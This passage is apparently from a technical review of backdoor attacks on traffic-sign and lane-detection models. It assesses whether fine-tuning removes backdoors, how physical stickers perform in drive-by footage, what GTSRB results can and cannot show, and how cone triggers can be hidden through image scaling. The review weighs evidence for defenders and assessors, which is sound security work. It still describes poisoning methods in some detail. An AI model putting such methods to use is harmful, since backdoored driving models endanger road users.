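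Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, support retraining the whole model by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model, usually on new data. They planted five kinds of backdoor in models trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday photographs, then fine-tuned every layer on GTSRB or on CIFAR-10, a photo set like CIFAR-100 but with ten classes. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the backdoors. For example, on CIFAR-10 the success rate of a BadNets-style attack fell from 94.5% to 22.1% over 100 passes through the data. Random guessing among ten classes would give about 10%.

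Another retraining schedule alternates between very large and small training steps. The large steps make the model forget the trigger, and the small ones preserve its accuracy. After one pass through the German sign data, this schedule reduced the same attack's success rate to 8.8%.

#### When the task stays the same

These results involve a change of task, which forces large changes to the weights. Fine-tuning a finished US sign model on more US signs gives much less protection against a backdoor. In one of Sha and colleagues' experiments without a change of task, a faint pattern blended into the images still triggered the backdoor 97.8% of the time after 100 passes of ordinary fine-tuning.

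*Fine-Pruning* (2018) tests the closest case for signs by repeating the random-target attack on the US detector. The attack succeeded 99.1% of the time before any defence and 92.1% after fine-tuning on clean signs, which slightly raised clean accuracy. The backdoor largely survives because training changes a neuron's weights only if the neuron affects the answers on the training images, and the neurons that respond only to the trigger are inactive on clean signs.

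Removing the least active neurons and then fine-tuning brought the rate down to 28.8%. This rate is the share of accuracy that the trigger destroys, so it also includes ordinary errors from covering the sign. On Gu and colleagues' figures, an untampered model would score about 9%, so the remaining backdoor accounts for somewhat less than the full 28.8%.

The attack in *Fine-Pruning* also used a high poisoning rate of 50%, with a triggered copy of every image in the training set. A backdoor planted with far fewer images might be easier to remove.

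Other work mostly suggests that ordinary fine-tuning is a weak defense against backdoors. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) cites experiments in which it was largely ineffective, whichever parts of the network the researchers retrained. In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022), a backdoored Faster R-CNN, the same type of detector as in the stop-sign study, stayed compromised after fine-tuning with 10% of the clean test images. That attack did not involve road signs.

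*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that most backdoors survived fine-tuning even on all the available clean data, with BadNets as the exception. That seems to conflict with the 92.1% in *Fine-Pruning*. The size of the training steps may be one reason. Sha and colleagues found that the backdoor still worked after 100 passes with the smallest steps they tried, but was gone after one pass with the largest. A supplier's statement that it fine-tuned a model is therefore of little use unless it also gives the layers, the data and the learning rate, which sets the step size.

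#### Small datasets and clean accuracy

How well a backdoor survives retraining also depends on the type of network. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack that alters only the fully connected layers. When the defender fine-tuned those layers for 20 passes over 390 clean GTSRB images, the attack success rate fell from 75.0% to 4.9% on a small convolutional network and from 60.8% to 21.9% on the larger ResNet-18. It fell only from 70.8% to 56.2% on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

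Clean accuracy did not show whether retraining had removed the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the small convolutional network regained almost all of its lost clean accuracy after one pass of retraining, but the attack still worked more than 99% of the time after 20 passes.

#### Attackers who expect full retraining

The results suggesting that full retraining protects against backdoors come from attacks that were not designed to survive it. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Poison-then-Hide* that earlier transfer attacks often fail when the developer fine-tunes the whole model on a different task, with success falling to 1–3%. They then built an attack to survive this fine-tuning, and it succeeded up to 97% of the time.

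Their attacker first simulates several versions of the developer's fine-tuning and looks for a trigger that works after all of them. The attacker then trains the model on the developer's likely task and the backdoor together, so that both rely on the same features and clean training is unlikely to erase them. A last round of training suppresses the backdoor until the developer's own fine-tuning brings it back. On satellite images, with "parking lot" as the target, the attack success rate was almost zero before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards. The latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues had a 2% success rate in the same test.

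The attacker has to guess the developer's task closely. When Jin and colleagues prepared the attack for photographs of house numbers and the developer fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the success rate by a stricter measure fell to 0.04%. Road signs are easier to guess than most tasks because their designs and large sets of sign photographs are public.

A physical version would be harder because the trigger in these experiments is a faint pattern that can change every pixel of the image, which a sticker on a sign cannot do. Jin and colleagues did not test traffic signs or physical objects, so it is unknown whether a backdoor with a sticker-sized trigger would also survive retraining.

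Six of the seven defences tested left much of the attack working, badly reduced accuracy on clean images, or failed once the developer fine-tuned again. The seventh was made for CLIP, a widely used model trained on images and captions. It flagged all five backdoored CLIP models and cut the attack success rate to about 2%.

Attackers can also look for the parts of a model that fine-tuning hardly changes, even when the developer retrains all of it. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) does this for models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. After the user fine-tuned on clean data, the backdoor worked 95.3% of the time in one simulator and 79.8% on physical robots, compared with 31.7% and 36.6% for an earlier attack. Some newer driving models also go directly from camera images to actions, though these tests did not involve driving.

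A developer adapting a downloaded sign model still benefits from retraining every layer on trusted data with a fairly high learning rate. This should remove a backdoor like the one in the Swedish test, and probably a latent one too. Starting from weights whose publisher and training history the developer can check is better protection against an attacker who expected full retraining.

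## Sign triggers filmed from moving cars

Gu and colleagues tested a physical trigger in only one photograph. As a car approaches a sign, its camera records the sign in dozens of frames, and the sticker looks bigger in each one. On a 4K camera with a 65-degree field of view, an ordinary 7.6 cm Post-it note would be about 4 pixels wide at 60 metres and 23 at 10 metres. Many detectors also shrink the image before processing it, which leaves the sticker with even fewer pixels. So a backdoor might work close to the sign and fail further away.

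### The drive-by study

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, tested backdoor triggers using real stickers on roadside signs. They fixed a phone to a dashboard and filmed in 4K while driving past at 30 to 80 km/h, at distances of 10 to 60 metres. The main trigger was a blue Post-it note, stuck at the top of the sign, at the bottom, at both, or outside the sign. In other videos they put a flower sticker at the bottom. They filmed in direct sun and in shade, and included videos with no sticker.

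The collection has 44 videos and more than 32,000 frames. Some show cars filmed from a drone for a separate test, so fewer than 44 show a drive past a sign. A car approaching a sign takes 2.3 seconds to go from 60 metres away to 10 at 80 km/h, and 6 seconds at 30 km/h. That gives about 70 or 180 frames if the camera records 30 a second. All the frames from one drive share the same sign, sticker and light, so they are closer to one test than to 70 or 180.

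Doan and colleagues show eight types of sign, including stop, give way, keep left and 80 km/h signs, that a backdoored detector reports as a 110 km/h limit when the trigger is present. The project's other page, *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, shows six types, again including stop signs, that the detector fails to report at all.

The main finding is that the usual poisoning method, pasting a trigger into training images digitally, does not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world, although it works on classifiers. One likely reason is that the trigger takes up a similar share of every cropped sign image, while a detector has to respond to it at many sizes.

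Doan and colleagues then designed MORPHING, a poisoning method for detectors. It treats a training image as a grid and fills empty cells with extra objects that carry the trigger. These objects come from separate photographs of real triggers, so the detector learns from stickers as a camera records them. The team calls the method "remarkably successful" and reports that it still works when the annotations are correct or the trigger in the training images is invisible. An auditor might still notice extra signs in odd parts of a street scene.

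### A second test on the same footage

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, reached a different result on pasted triggers. They trained four common types of detector on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a collection of street photographs, and tested them on Doan and colleagues' physical sign images with the blue trigger. They compared three attacks:

- BadDet, an earlier attack, pastes a trigger onto a sign and changes the annotation, much as Gu and colleagues did.
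- MORPHING adds extra objects with photographed triggers.
- BadDet+, their own attack, also changes the training code. It adds a penalty whenever the detector confidently gives a triggered sign its true class, so the attacker needs control of training.

Dunnett and colleagues also measured the "true detection rate", the share of triggered signs for which the detector still reports the true class. Earlier studies had left this out. They added it because a detector can draw two boxes around one sign and give each a different class, and the attack success rate counts every sign for which the detector reports the attacker's class, even if it also reports the true class. In the table, the true detection rate is in brackets. The results are averages over three sticker positions.

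| Detector | BadDet (pasted trigger) | MORPHING | BadDet+ (changed training code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 79.8% (81.2%) | 76.7% (82.7%) | 85.2% (44.4%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.1% (99.0%) | 75.7% (84.0%) | 89.8% (26.8%) |
| DINO | 79.8% (22.2%) | 42.1% (34.3%) | 81.5% (18.5%) |
| YOLOv5 | 82.1% (21.8%) | 73.7% (30.1%) | 67.7% (30.9%) |

Pasted triggers had a higher attack success rate than MORPHING on all four detectors. This may be partly because Dunnett and colleagues sorted signs into broad groups instead of individual types, and swapping one broad group for another may be easier for a detector to learn. Their figures therefore don't measure how often a stop sign was detected as a 110 km/h sign.

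The two studies do agree on the direction of the effect. When the attack used pasted triggers, its success rate was lower on real stickers than on pasted ones, by about 14 points for three of the four detectors and 2 points for Faster R-CNN. With MORPHING, the success rate was higher on real stickers for all four, as expected from a method that uses photographs of them. The gap between pasted and real triggers may therefore be too small to rule out an attack that uses only pasted ones.

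The pasted attack looks weaker still given the figures in brackets. Faster R-CNN reported the false sign 94.1% of the time and the true sign 99.0% of the time, so it must have reported both for at least 93.1% of signs. The car's response then depends on which box has the higher confidence and on how later software handles two labels for one sign. DINO and YOLOv5 dropped the true sign more often because in training they match each sign to one predicted box, so a false annotation acts on that box directly. FCOS and Faster R-CNN match several overlapping boxes to the same sign, and some of those can keep the true class.

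Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone reliably replaces the true sign only on DINO and YOLOv5, and only when the attacker alters more than half of the training images. A single annotator would normally handle a much smaller share. The training set had only about 2,500 images, though, so an attacker might be able to alter the roughly 1,250 required if an attack needs a fixed number of images rather than a fixed share.

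Making a sign disappear was harder. When the researchers pasted a trigger onto signs and deleted their annotations, Faster R-CNN failed to report the true sign for 0.5% of the filmed signs, FCOS for 14.5%, YOLOv5 for 35.5% and DINO for 70.3%. BadDet+ raised these rates to between 59.6% and 85.2%. MORPHING reached 7.7% to 54.9%, but Dunnett and colleagues had changed it to hide any type of sign, so this did not directly repeat the original test.

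### Counting frames and counting approaches

Dunnett and colleagues score each appearance of a sign separately. The share of misread frames does not show whether the car had the sign wrong when it had to act on it, which would matter more to a driver.

Suppose a car reads a sign ten times as it approaches, and six readings give the attacker's class. In the table, W is a wrong reading and R is a correct one, listed from farthest to nearest.

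| When the sticker works | Readings | Car uses the most common of all ten | Car locks the first class it reads three times in a row | Car uses the most common of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at a distance | W W W W W W R R R R | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Only up close | R R R R W W W W W W | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Both rows have a 60% attack success rate per frame. If every approach looks like the second row, a car that settles on a reading early gets every sign right, and a car that relies on its last three readings gets every sign wrong. Ten approaches could also produce the same 60% if the car misreads the sign in every frame of six and in no frame of the other four.

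The second row is the more likely pattern for a sticker, because a sticker covers so few pixels at a distance. This pattern favours systems that lock a sign's class, such as the one Mishra and colleagues built, provided they lock it before the sticker starts to work. If they lock it later, the car may keep the wrong class. Commercial cars that remember a sign until they have passed it have the same weakness.

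Voting over several frames does not always help either. If each frame had the same independent chance $p$ of giving the attacker's class, then a majority vote over five frames would go wrong with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}.$$

The vote is wrong 32% of the time when $p$ is 40%, 68% when $p$ is 60%, and 99% when $p$ is 90%. So voting reduces errors only if the backdoor fails in most frames. Ordinary misreadings may be spread over several classes and split the vote, but a targeted backdoor gives the same wrong class each time. Real frames are not independent, so the true figures would differ, and measuring the difference would require counting wrong votes per approach.

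### Chipped paint and fluorescent ink

Two other studies used less conspicuous triggers on real signs, and both counted success per photograph.

In *Stealthy Physical Backdoor Attacks against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* (2025), Jiang, Li and colleagues used chipped paint along the edge of a sign as the trigger. They trained ResNet50 and VGG16 classifiers on GTSRB and on TSRD, a Chinese sign dataset. In 5% of the training images, they automatically located the sign's edge, whitened some pixels along it to imitate chipping and relabeled the image as the attacker's class. For the physical test, they imitated the chipping on 10 real signs and took 1,000 photographs.

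The attack success rate on those photographs was 93.5% for ResNet50 and 91.7% for VGG16 with GTSRB, and 92.9% and 91.5% with TSRD, compared with 96.1% to 99.7% on digitally edited images. Clean accuracy in the digital test fell by about one percentage point or less. The paper gives no distances, speeds or locations for the photographs, and the models were classifiers, so this is an easier test than the drive-by one.

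Real signs often have chipped paint, so a model with a backdoor that responded to any chipping would misread old signs. In Jiang and colleagues' first version, random chips triggered the ResNet50 backdoor in 80.5% of TSRD images and 87.7% of GTSRB images. After they added another 5% of training images with random chips and correct annotations, the rate fell to 0.05% or less. Ordinary testing would probably reveal the first version if the test set had enough worn signs, but the second would be much harder to find. Both results come from digitally edited images, so it is uncertain how the model would treat naturally weathered signs.

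A second attack used a coloured filter lens over the car's camera and succeeded 90.5% to 96.2% of the time. The attacker needs access to the vehicle, so this is a different risk from a trigger on the road.

In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) painted the trigger, a red heart, on the upper half of signs in ink that is transparent except under an ultraviolet lamp. The attacker controls the training and publishes the backdoored model for others to download. The test used 104 photographs of the trigger on signs 60 cm across, with the camera and the lamp both 5 metres away.

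Two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv11, produced the result the attacker wanted in 96% to 100% of those 104 photographs, whether the aim was to hide a sign, make one appear on a blank board or change a sign's class. The lowest figure corresponds to four failures. The paper does not report how many signs or places the photographs cover.

The attack success rate fell sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign. Yuan and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a car acts on a sign only once it has come close and recognised it. That may be true of some systems, but one that reads signs early could settle on the correct class before the trigger works. At 50 km/h, a car takes almost 3 seconds to go from 60 metres to 20 metres from the sign, and reaches it 1.4 seconds later.

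Brighter light also weakened this trigger, reducing its success rate on Faster R-CNN from 100% at 1,000 lux to 88.5% at 3,000 lux. Yet the same study reports 95.2% in sunny weather, even though an overcast day is often around 10,000 lux and direct sun can reach 100,000. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the signs were in shade or the lamp was unusually effective that day, and the paper gives no light readings for the weather test.

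### How much the samples can support

Yuan and colleagues claim "practical applicability in realistic driving environments", but they acknowledge that they tested the model and not the vehicle. Doan and colleagues say their study establishes the "credibility and seriousness of this threat". Their claim has better support, because the signs, stickers and moving car were all real.

| Study | Signs and sites | Images | Camera |
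|---|---|---|---|
| Doan and colleagues | At least 8 types of roadside sign | Part of a set of 44 videos | Moving at 30–80 km/h, 10–60 m away |
| Jiang and colleagues | 10 signs, sites not given | 1,000 photographs | Distance and speed not given |
| Yuan and colleagues | Number of signs not given, on a closed road | 104 photographs | 5 m away in the main test |

The number of photographs makes the smaller studies look more precise than they are. If Jiang and colleagues took 100 photographs of each sign, a rate of 93.5% could mean that the attack always worked on nine signs and usually failed on the tenth. At 95% confidence, even success on all ten signs would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%. Showing at the same confidence that an attack works on at least 95% of signs would take 59 signs without a failure.

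The drive-by evidence is limited because it all comes from one collection. Dunnett and colleagues tried more detectors and attacks on it but filmed no new roads, signs or cars. The footage also came from a phone on a dashboard rather than a car's own camera, and the studies tested research detectors without the tracking, map checks and memory that a commercial system may add.

Someone could close part of this gap without filming anything. Doan and colleagues released videos with the frames in order, so a researcher could run a tracker on them and count each approach as one success or failure. Running an untampered detector on the same videos would show how many of the errors the sticker causes by itself. But the licence allows only non-commercial use, so a manufacturer would need permission or its own footage, ideally from the camera it intends to sell.

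## What results on the German sign benchmark do and do not show

Much of the research on sign backdoors uses GTSRB, the German benchmark of cropped sign photographs, to avoid the slow work of filming from a moving car. Attack success rates of 99% are common on GTSRB, and an assessor has to work out what they mean for a vehicle.

### 1,728 signs, 30 pictures of each

A group based mainly in Bochum built GTSRB from about 10 hours of daytime video, recorded while driving around Germany in March, October and November 2010. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes how they marked 144,769 images of 2,416 signs in that footage. They then dropped any sign with fewer than 30 images and any class with fewer than nine signs, and kept 30 evenly spaced frames of each remaining sign. Each set of 30, called a track, shows one sign as the car approaches, small at first and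 often blurred at the end. The signs range from 15 by 15 pixels to 222 by 193.

The German sign benchmark has 51,840 images in 43 classes, but they show only 1,728 different signs. The official test set has 12,630 images of 421 signs, fewer than ten signs per class on average. A class needed only nine signs to be included, and about a quarter of them went into the test set, so the rarest classes have about two signs there. Speed limits make up a third of the dataset, so a model can score well overall while doing badly on a rare sign.

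People and machines both classify nearly all the test images correctly. A group of 32 people who divided the test set among themselves got 98.84% right, and the best individual, who labeled the whole set, got 99.22%. A committee of neural networks reached 99.46%. The top score on the leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik, which runs the benchmark, is now 99.71%.

Small differences in accuracy on GTSRB can come from a few signs. The committee beat the best person by about 30 images, which is the size of one track, and more than 15% of the committee's errors came from a single overexposed right-of-way sign. The contest's first round, on an earlier test set, was just as close, with people third behind two machine entries at 98.98% and 98.97% (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011, *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*).

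### Why backdoor researchers adopted it

GTSRB images are small, and researchers often resize them to 32 by 32 pixels, so models train quickly. Even in 2011, each network in the committee that won the GTSRB competition trained in about two hours. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2019), which introduced a method for detecting backdoored models, trained 4,000 GTSRB models, half of them with backdoors. Training that many full driving systems would be impractical.

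The German sign benchmark is now a standard dataset in backdoor research. It is one of four datasets in *BackdoorBench* (2024), which covers 20 attacks and 32 defences in 11,492 pairings. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), it was also used to test two well-known defences, Neural Cleanse and ABS. Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small pattern that pushes any image into one class, and ABS looks for single neurons that have the same effect.

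Researchers also use road signs to illustrate the harm a backdoor could cause. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a yellow square that makes a network read a stop sign as a 120 km/h limit, and warns that a car might speed up and cause a catastrophe. The researchers made the square by raising the red and green values of the pixels by 60 out of 255, which tints the sign, whereas a real sticker would cover it.

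In the 2022 study, the trigger was a white triangle and the target was the first class on the list, which in GTSRB is the 20 km/h limit. A car with this backdoor would therefore slow down. The experiment is a fair test of defences, but the researchers did not design it around what would be dangerous on a road.

### Two studies of sign backdoors

*Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks* (Rehman, Ekelhart and Mayer, 2019) evaluates poisoning attacks on several traffic-sign datasets. Testing on more than one dataset helps show whether an attack depends on some quirk of the German images.

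A workshop paper by Reif and colleagues, from Radboud University and the German Aerospace Center (DLR), covers GTSRB in more detail. They trained a network with eight convolutional layers on 64 by 64 pixel images. The trigger was a yellow rectangle or ellipse that varied randomly in shade, size and position, and they relabeled each poisoned image as a 100 km/h speed limit sign.

| Share of training images poisoned | Accuracy on clean images | Triggered images read as 100 km/h |
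|---|---|---|
| None | 97.14% | 3.31% |
| 5% | 97.08% | 99.03% |
| 10% | 95.14% | 99.75% |
| 20% | 96.28% | 99.64% |
| 50% | 94.78% | 99.95% |
| 70% | 92.32% | 99.92% |

The untampered model's 3.31% is not an error rate, because Reif and colleagues put the trigger on every test image, including the 3.56% that showed 100 km/h signs.

With 5% of the images poisoned, clean accuracy fell by 0.06 points. The model with 10% poisoned did worse on clean images than the one with 20%, so accuracy seems to vary by a point or so between training runs, which is much more than that drop. Repeating each run several times would show how much of any drop comes from the poisoning.

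In a clean-annotation attack, Reif and colleagues put a green rectangle of fixed size, shade and position on some of the 100 km/h training images and left the annotations unchanged. Poisoning 5% of that class made the model misread 22.9% of triggered test images as 100 km/h. Poisoning 10% raised the rate to 79.3%, and poisoning 30%, about 1% of the whole training set, raised it to 93.5%.

In both versions, the researchers hid the trigger in the pixels that survive when software shrinks the image. To make room for it, they first enlarged every picture to 800 by 800 pixels, although the largest sign in GTSRB is only 222 pixels across. A car's full camera frame is big enough to hide a trigger this way, but a cropped sign usually isn't. The attack is therefore a more realistic threat to a detector, which processes the whole frame, than to the classifier they tested.

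Reif and colleagues also stuck real stickers on signs, then used a detector to find each sign and the backdoored classifier to read it. A yellow sticker made the classifier read the sign as 100 km/h, while pink and green ones had no effect. They call the effect reliable across different lighting, angles and distances, but do not give the number of signs, photographs or failures. The green trigger was harder to reproduce, because the sticker had to be close to the trained shade and roughly where the pasted rectangle had been.

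### From a cropped picture to a road

#### Finding the sign

*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) describes GTSRB as suitable only for classification, because its images typically have only class labels. The Bochum group released a separate detection benchmark in 2013, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's news page.

Every GTSRB image contains a sign, and the model has to choose one of 43 types. It cannot answer "no sign", so results on the dataset cannot show whether a trigger makes a model miss a stop sign or detect one on a blank wall.

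How much this matters depends on the design of the car's system. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) distinguish single-stage systems, which find and classify signs together, from two-stage systems, which find anything that looks like a sign and pass each region to a classifier. A GTSRB model could serve as that classifier, so the results describe one component of a two-stage system. They are weaker evidence about single-stage systems, because Doan and colleagues found pasted triggers much less effective on detectors than on classifiers.

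In their own attack, Zimmer and colleagues projected infrared patterns onto signs to fool untampered models, without using a backdoor. The attack worked up to 100% of the time on both designs, including in tests from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. A classification error can therefore persist through the detection step, at least at low speed.

#### A pasted trigger on a tiny image

An ordinary Post-it note on a sign 60 cm wide would be about three pixels wide in a 32-by-32 image. Pasting the trigger on after resizing makes it equally sharp in every image. If the camera recorded the sign at 15 pixels across, a real note would be about two pixels wide, and enlarging the image would blur it into the sign.

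The trigger's position can also be unrealistic. The white triangle in the 2022 study was always in the bottom-left corner of the picture. With a round sign, that corner is background, so a real version of the triangle would have to hang in the air beside the sign. Reif and colleagues varied the position of their yellow trigger during training, which makes the result more relevant to real stickers. Their green trigger performed poorly away from its trained position, which suggests that fixed-position results may not carry over to other positions.

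#### Frames of the same sign on both sides

Stallkamp and colleagues, who made GTSRB, put all 30 frames of each sign in either the training set or the test set. The frames are so alike that a model tested on a sign it has trained on may recognise that particular sign. In their 2011 paper, they complained that an earlier study of Spanish signs did not make clear whether its data had been split this way.

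Holding back a random 20% of the training images for testing removes this protection. For any test image, the chance that all 29 other frames of the same sign are also held back is $0.2^{29}$, which is effectively zero, so almost every test image has a near-duplicate in the training data. This inflates clean accuracy and could hide damage from the poisoning.

Reif and colleagues split their training data at random in this way. They used only two frames per sign but added many rotated, cropped and relit copies, so near-copies probably ended up in both the training and validation sets. This affects only the validation results, because the figures in the table come from the official test images, which show different signs.

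#### One country's signs

GTSRB contains German signs filmed in daylight with one model of camera. It leaves out 27 of the 70 classes in the original footage because too few examples remained. A model that works well on it would need retraining to recognize American speed limit signs, which are rectangular and carry text.

The benchmark's restriction to German signs is probably its least important gap for judging a backdoor. Gu and colleagues' stickers worked on US signs, and the latent backdoor worked on a US dataset after transfer from a German one. A network seems to learn a pasted square easily whatever sign is underneath. The country matters more for the consequences of an attack, since a speed limit that is plausible on a German motorway may be implausible on an American road.

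#### One frame at a time

The Bochum group shuffled the test images so that nobody could work out the answers by matching frames of the same sign. As a result, the official test cannot show what happens when a system tracks a sign and combines several readings.

The training images are still grouped by track, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's dataset page. A researcher could therefore hold back whole tracks, add a trigger that grows with the sign, and combine the model's predictions over 30 frames by voting. This would give a failure rate per sign instead of per picture, but it still wouldn't test detection.

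Zimmer and colleagues argue that a map often won't correct a wrong sign reading, because maps can be missing or out of date on new roads and in construction zones. They also expect that a car will probably brake if it detects a 20 km/h sign where its map lists 80. They did not test this, but if they are right, checking signs against a map could replace one wrong action with another.

### Commercial systems that remember a sign

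Tests on production cars show that the rest of the driving system can change a result substantially. Wang and colleagues' sign-hiding stickers succeeded only 6.67% of the time on commercial vehicles, and three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for 60 seconds. They concluded that success rates per frame could be misleading and defined new measures for the whole system.

Suppose that one detection is enough to store a sign, and that the camera captures $n$ frames as the car approaches. If an attack hides the sign in each frame with probability $h$, independently, the car misses the sign completely with probability

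$$P_{\text{hidden}} = h^n.$$

If an attack instead makes the model see a sign that isn't there, with probability $a$ in each frame, the car stores a false sign with probability

$$P_{\text{false}} = 1 - (1-a)^n.$$

If a system stores a sign after one detection and each approach gives 30 independent frames, an attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames succeeds on only 4% of approaches, while one that creates a false sign in 10% of frames succeeds on 96%. Storing detections therefore protects against hidden signs but makes false-sign attacks more effective. Real systems may require several detections before they store a sign, and real frames are not independent, so these numbers only show the direction of the effect.

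Later work on false signs fits this pattern. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make patterns that look like advertisements or graffiti to people but like traffic signs to a model. The patterns worked 97% of the time in tests with two types of sign on commercial systems from two leading car brands. Memory may explain part of the gap between this and Wang and colleagues' 6.67%, but the attack method was also newer and built to transfer between models, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from memory.

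A misread sign is a harder case than a hidden or false one because the outcome depends on whether the new reading overrides the one in memory. Wang and colleagues discuss this as a limitation of their study.

| Attacker's aim | Effect of sign memory | Can GTSRB test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a real sign | Makes it harder, since one good reading may be enough | No, the model must always name a sign |
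| Create a false sign | Makes it easier, since one bad reading may last | No, every image contains a sign |
| Change a sign's class | Depends on whether a new reading replaces the old one | Yes, but only in single images |

#### What carries over to backdoors

These tests used adversarial examples on untampered models. The findings about memory should also apply to backdoors, because the car stores its model's output in both cases. They suggest, for instance, that a backdoor that hides signs is less dangerous than its success rate per image implies. Dunnett and colleagues' best hiding attack worked on about 85% of sign appearances. If an attack succeeded independently at that rate in each of 30 frames, the car would miss the sign in all of them on fewer than 1% of approaches. The true figure would be higher, because the same sticker and light affect every frame and so failures cluster.

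Success rates for adversarial stickers do not carry over to backdoors, because a backdoor does not need to transfer between models. A low sticker success rate on a particular car is therefore no evidence that its sign model is free of backdoors.

An attacker could also exploit the system's memory of earlier readings by poisoning images of small, distant signs so that the wrong reading comes first. How well this works would depend on whether the camera can make out the trigger at that distance, which tests on cropped images resized to a standard 32 pixels cannot show.

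### Using a GTSRB result

GTSRB is useful for comparing methods under equal conditions. *Universal Litmus Patterns* tested how well its new method and Neural Cleanse could tell clean models from backdoored ones, using the same models for both. It measured this by AUC, the chance that a method rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, where guessing scores 0.5. The new method scored 0.9 and Neural Cleanse 0.74, and Neural Cleanse was about 90,000 times slower. The test models had triggers and class pairs that the new method had not seen in training, which makes the comparison more convincing.

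Comparisons between separate papers are much less reliable. *BackdoorBench* was created because differences in settings had led to unfair comparisons and unreliable conclusions. Even under equal conditions, GTSRB is more useful for comparing defences than attacks. Simple attacks already succeed about 99% of the time, so an improvement from 99.0% to 99.6% is little evidence that an attack would work better on a road.

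An assessor cannot convert a GTSRB figure into a rate of missed stops without also knowing how often the detector finds a sign with the sticker on it, how the errors are spread over the car's approach to a sign, which reading the car keeps, and whether a map or the driver corrects it. The figure is also usually an average over all classes, and a third of the images are speed limits. An assessor should at least ask for the result on stop signs alone and the number of different signs it is based on.

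The same caution applies to favourable results for defences. If a supplier reports that a defence cut the attack success rate on GTSRB from 99% to 2%, that result justifies testing the defence on the supplier's own detector, with real stickers and video, before relying on it.

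## Traffic cones as triggers for lane detection

To plant a backdoor in a lane detection model, an attacker has to train it to draw a lane line in the wrong place. Han and colleagues describe their 2022 study as the first to do this. They planted backdoors in four models trained on TuSimple, then tested the attack on two vehicles with real traffic cones on the road.

### One cone upright, one on its side

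A road trigger should look ordinary, so that drivers, road workers and people checking the training images ignore it, but it should almost never appear by chance. If a backdoor responded to any traffic cone, affected cars would misread the lane at every set of roadworks and the developer would soon find out.

Cones meet the first requirement but not the second, so Han and colleagues used a specific arrangement of two cones placed close together, one upright and one fallen, in the adjacent lane near the boundary. They say that the backdoor activates only when both the shape and the position are right. The position may also help the attack because obstacle detection is unlikely to make the car brake for cones outside its own lane.

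Their search of common traffic datasets found no such arrangement, but this is weaker evidence of rarity than it sounds. If they had checked only TuSimple's 3,626 training images, finding none would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about one image in 1,200. Each image is the last frame of a separate 20-frame clip, so if a clip lasts about a second, that rate is one appearance every 20 minutes of driving. They searched more than one dataset, so the true upper limit is lower, but they do not say how many images they checked.

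They also do not report how the models responded to two upright cones, a single fallen cone, or the correct pair in the wrong place. They do not describe training on correctly annotated images that nearly match the trigger, as Jiang and colleagues did with chipped paint, so their backdoor may respond to more cone arrangements than they intended. That would make it easier to set off by accident, and easier for a developer to find by trying different cone layouts.

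Liao and colleagues used the cone attack as a baseline for their own attack and consider its pasted trigger conspicuous. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) describes existing lane attacks as less effective when the viewpoint, weather or lighting changes.

### Bent annotations

In what Han and colleagues call a poison-annotation attack, the attacker pastes the cones into a training image and redraws one lane boundary. The annotation becomes

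$$[\,l_1, \dots, f(l_k), \dots, l_n\,],$$

where $l_k$ is the boundary beside the cones and $f(l_k)$ is the same boundary bent in the wrong direction. The other boundaries keep their correct points. In the published example, the altered line crosses the real marking and leads into the lane on the left.

Anyone who draws the annotated lines over the picture can see this tampering, because one line leaves the paint near a pair of cones. Han and colleagues accept this, and say the attack works only if the developer cannot inspect the images by hand, for example because there are too many. But an object detector can pick out the images that contain cones so that staff can check just those, though the developer has to suspect cones first.

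### Pictures that change when they shrink

The clean-annotation attack is designed to get past that inspection. It exploits image scaling, which shrinks each camera image to the size a network accepts. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) showed that an attacker can alter a picture so that it looks different after shrinking. Quiring and Rieck used this to hide backdoor triggers in training images in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020), and Reif and colleagues hid their sign triggers the same way.

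In the lane version, the full-size picture might show a road bending right and be annotated that way. After shrinking, it shows a road bending left, with the two cones beside the lane. The annotation still describes a right-hand bend, so the network learns to detect a left-hand bend as a right-hand one when the cones are present. Someone inspecting the original file sees no cones and a correct annotation.

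This is possible because some pixels count for more than others when software shrinks an image. The software computes each pixel of the small picture from a window of pixels in the large one, and moves the window along in steps. If the steps are longer than the window is wide, it skips some pixels altogether. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give an upper limit on the share of pixels that the software uses:

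$$r \leq \frac{\sigma_h \, \sigma_v}{\beta_h \, \beta_v}$$

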